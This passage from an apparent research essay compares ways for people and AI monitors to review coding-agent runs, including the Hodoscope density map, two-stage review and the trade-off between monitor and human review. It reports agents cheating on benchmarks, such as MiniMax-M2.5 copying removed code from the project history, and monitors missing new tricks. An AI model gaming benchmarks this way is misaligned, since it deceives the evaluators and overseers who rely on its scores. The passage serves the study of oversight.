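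Five people used an ordinary text viewer and then the diagrams to find runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. With each display, they had ten minutes for five tasks. They got 2 of 25 tasks right with the text viewer and 21 of 25 with the diagrams, though some of the gain may have come from practice. The tasks suited visual search, and none involved judging whether an agent had misbehaved. A short program could have found the repeated commands.

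*AgentGUI* (2026) used a better study design to compare two displays, with half of the eight participants starting on each. Participants answered questions about what the agent had done, how it had spent its time and what had gone wrong. These questions measure how well people follow a run, which overseers need to do, but someone who follows every step can still approve a bad one.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, designed their display to reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. It compares groups of runs, such as those of several AI models on the same tasks. A language model first summarises each action in two lines, leaving out details such as file names. The software then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together. For every point on the map, it calculates:

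difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Areas where one group is unusually active appear in red, and a reviewer can click on a point to read the action behind it. The software can also suggest a list of actions to read, mostly from red areas but spread across the map so that the reviewer doesn't see many copies of the same action.

Zhong and colleagues applied this to more than 63,000 actions by coding agents. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents rewrite code that the test's designers have removed. The map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked through the project's history unusually often. The designers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. After they removed the history, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 percentage points each.

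The researchers also found known forms of cheating in two other sets of runs. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case.

| Set of runs | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0, with the original code in the history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, with tasks that agents can pass only by cheating | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with future fixes in the history | 3 | 29 |

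On Commit0, the cheating was so common that random reading would have found it almost as quickly. The display helped much more on ImpossibleBench, where clear cases made up only 1.1% of the actions. These figures show how soon a bad action reaches the reviewer, not whether the reviewer recognises it, because the researchers used fixed rules to decide what counted as a clear case. They also reviewed the actions in their case studies themselves. Each review took less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions, but programmers who know less about how agents cheat might take longer or miss the problem.

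The method needs a suitable comparison group. If every model cheats in the same way, no group stands out. A bad action that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster, so a reviewer using the display could easily miss an agent that deletes a database once. A red area may only mean that a model fixes bugs differently, so the reviewer still has to judge what the actions were for.

A display like this could improve the second part of two-stage review. A company could select the 100 unflagged actions that differ most from those of an earlier, trusted agent, instead of 100 at random. If this made bad actions three times as common in the sample, careful review would catch about 2.7 of them instead of 0.9 in the same 16.7 hours. The factor of three is invented because the published figures cover mainly how soon the first case appears. Also, 12 bad actions of different kinds might not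 cluster at all.

### Do automatic monitors make quick human review redundant?

The same proposal for visual monitoring concedes that weaker, trusted AI systems can probably do anything a person can do in a few minutes. If so, they could take over quick review at lower cost and without tiring. Anthropic's results fit this argument, since its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where people refused 14%.

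A human reviewer helps only by catching bad actions that the monitor misses. If a monitor stopped 89% of the 20 bad actions in the invented example, about 2 would remain. A quick reviewer who caught 40% of those would catch 0.9 on average, but would take 2.8 hours and raise up to 49 false alarms. People may also tend to miss the same actions as the monitor. Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the commands that its classifier allowed, and at that rate the reviewer would catch 0.1 on average. These figures make it hard to justify quick human review of every action.

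The best argument for keeping people involved is that an AI monitor may not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching a project's history for the correct fix. The model called the search a routine step, and recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the trick. This was a single example, and newer models may do better. Zhong and colleagues claim only that developers can't count on AI monitors to catch things nobody has told them about, not that the monitors will always be unreliable.

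A person who saw that one action might well have approved it too, because programmers routinely look through a project's history. In the SWE-bench runs, the researchers could see a cluster of 79 such actions, 2% of one model's total. Their advantage came from comparing thousands of actions, so a monitor given the same map might also have noticed the cluster. Testing both people and AI monitors with the map would show whether human judgment adds anything at this point.

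Once people have found a new trick, they can describe it in the monitors' instructions, but this can make a monitor catch less cheating. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several AI monitors and measured the share of cheating runs each caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The share rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, but fell from 86% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.4-mini, perhaps because the examples narrowed what it looked for. A developer could avoid this drop by leaving the original monitor unchanged and running a separate check for the new trick.

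The proposal also argues that people would have time to review rare, high-stakes decisions themselves. But there is little reason to rush decisions that are rare. If an agent asks to delete a customer database ten times a year, ten minutes of careful review for each request takes less than two hours a year. Quick human judgment makes more sense when a decision is both serious and urgent, such as whether to cut off an agent that seems to be copying customer records to an unknown address. The person might have a minute to decide, and a display showing how this run differed from the previous thousand could be more useful than the log. None of the experiments on displays tested people in that situation.
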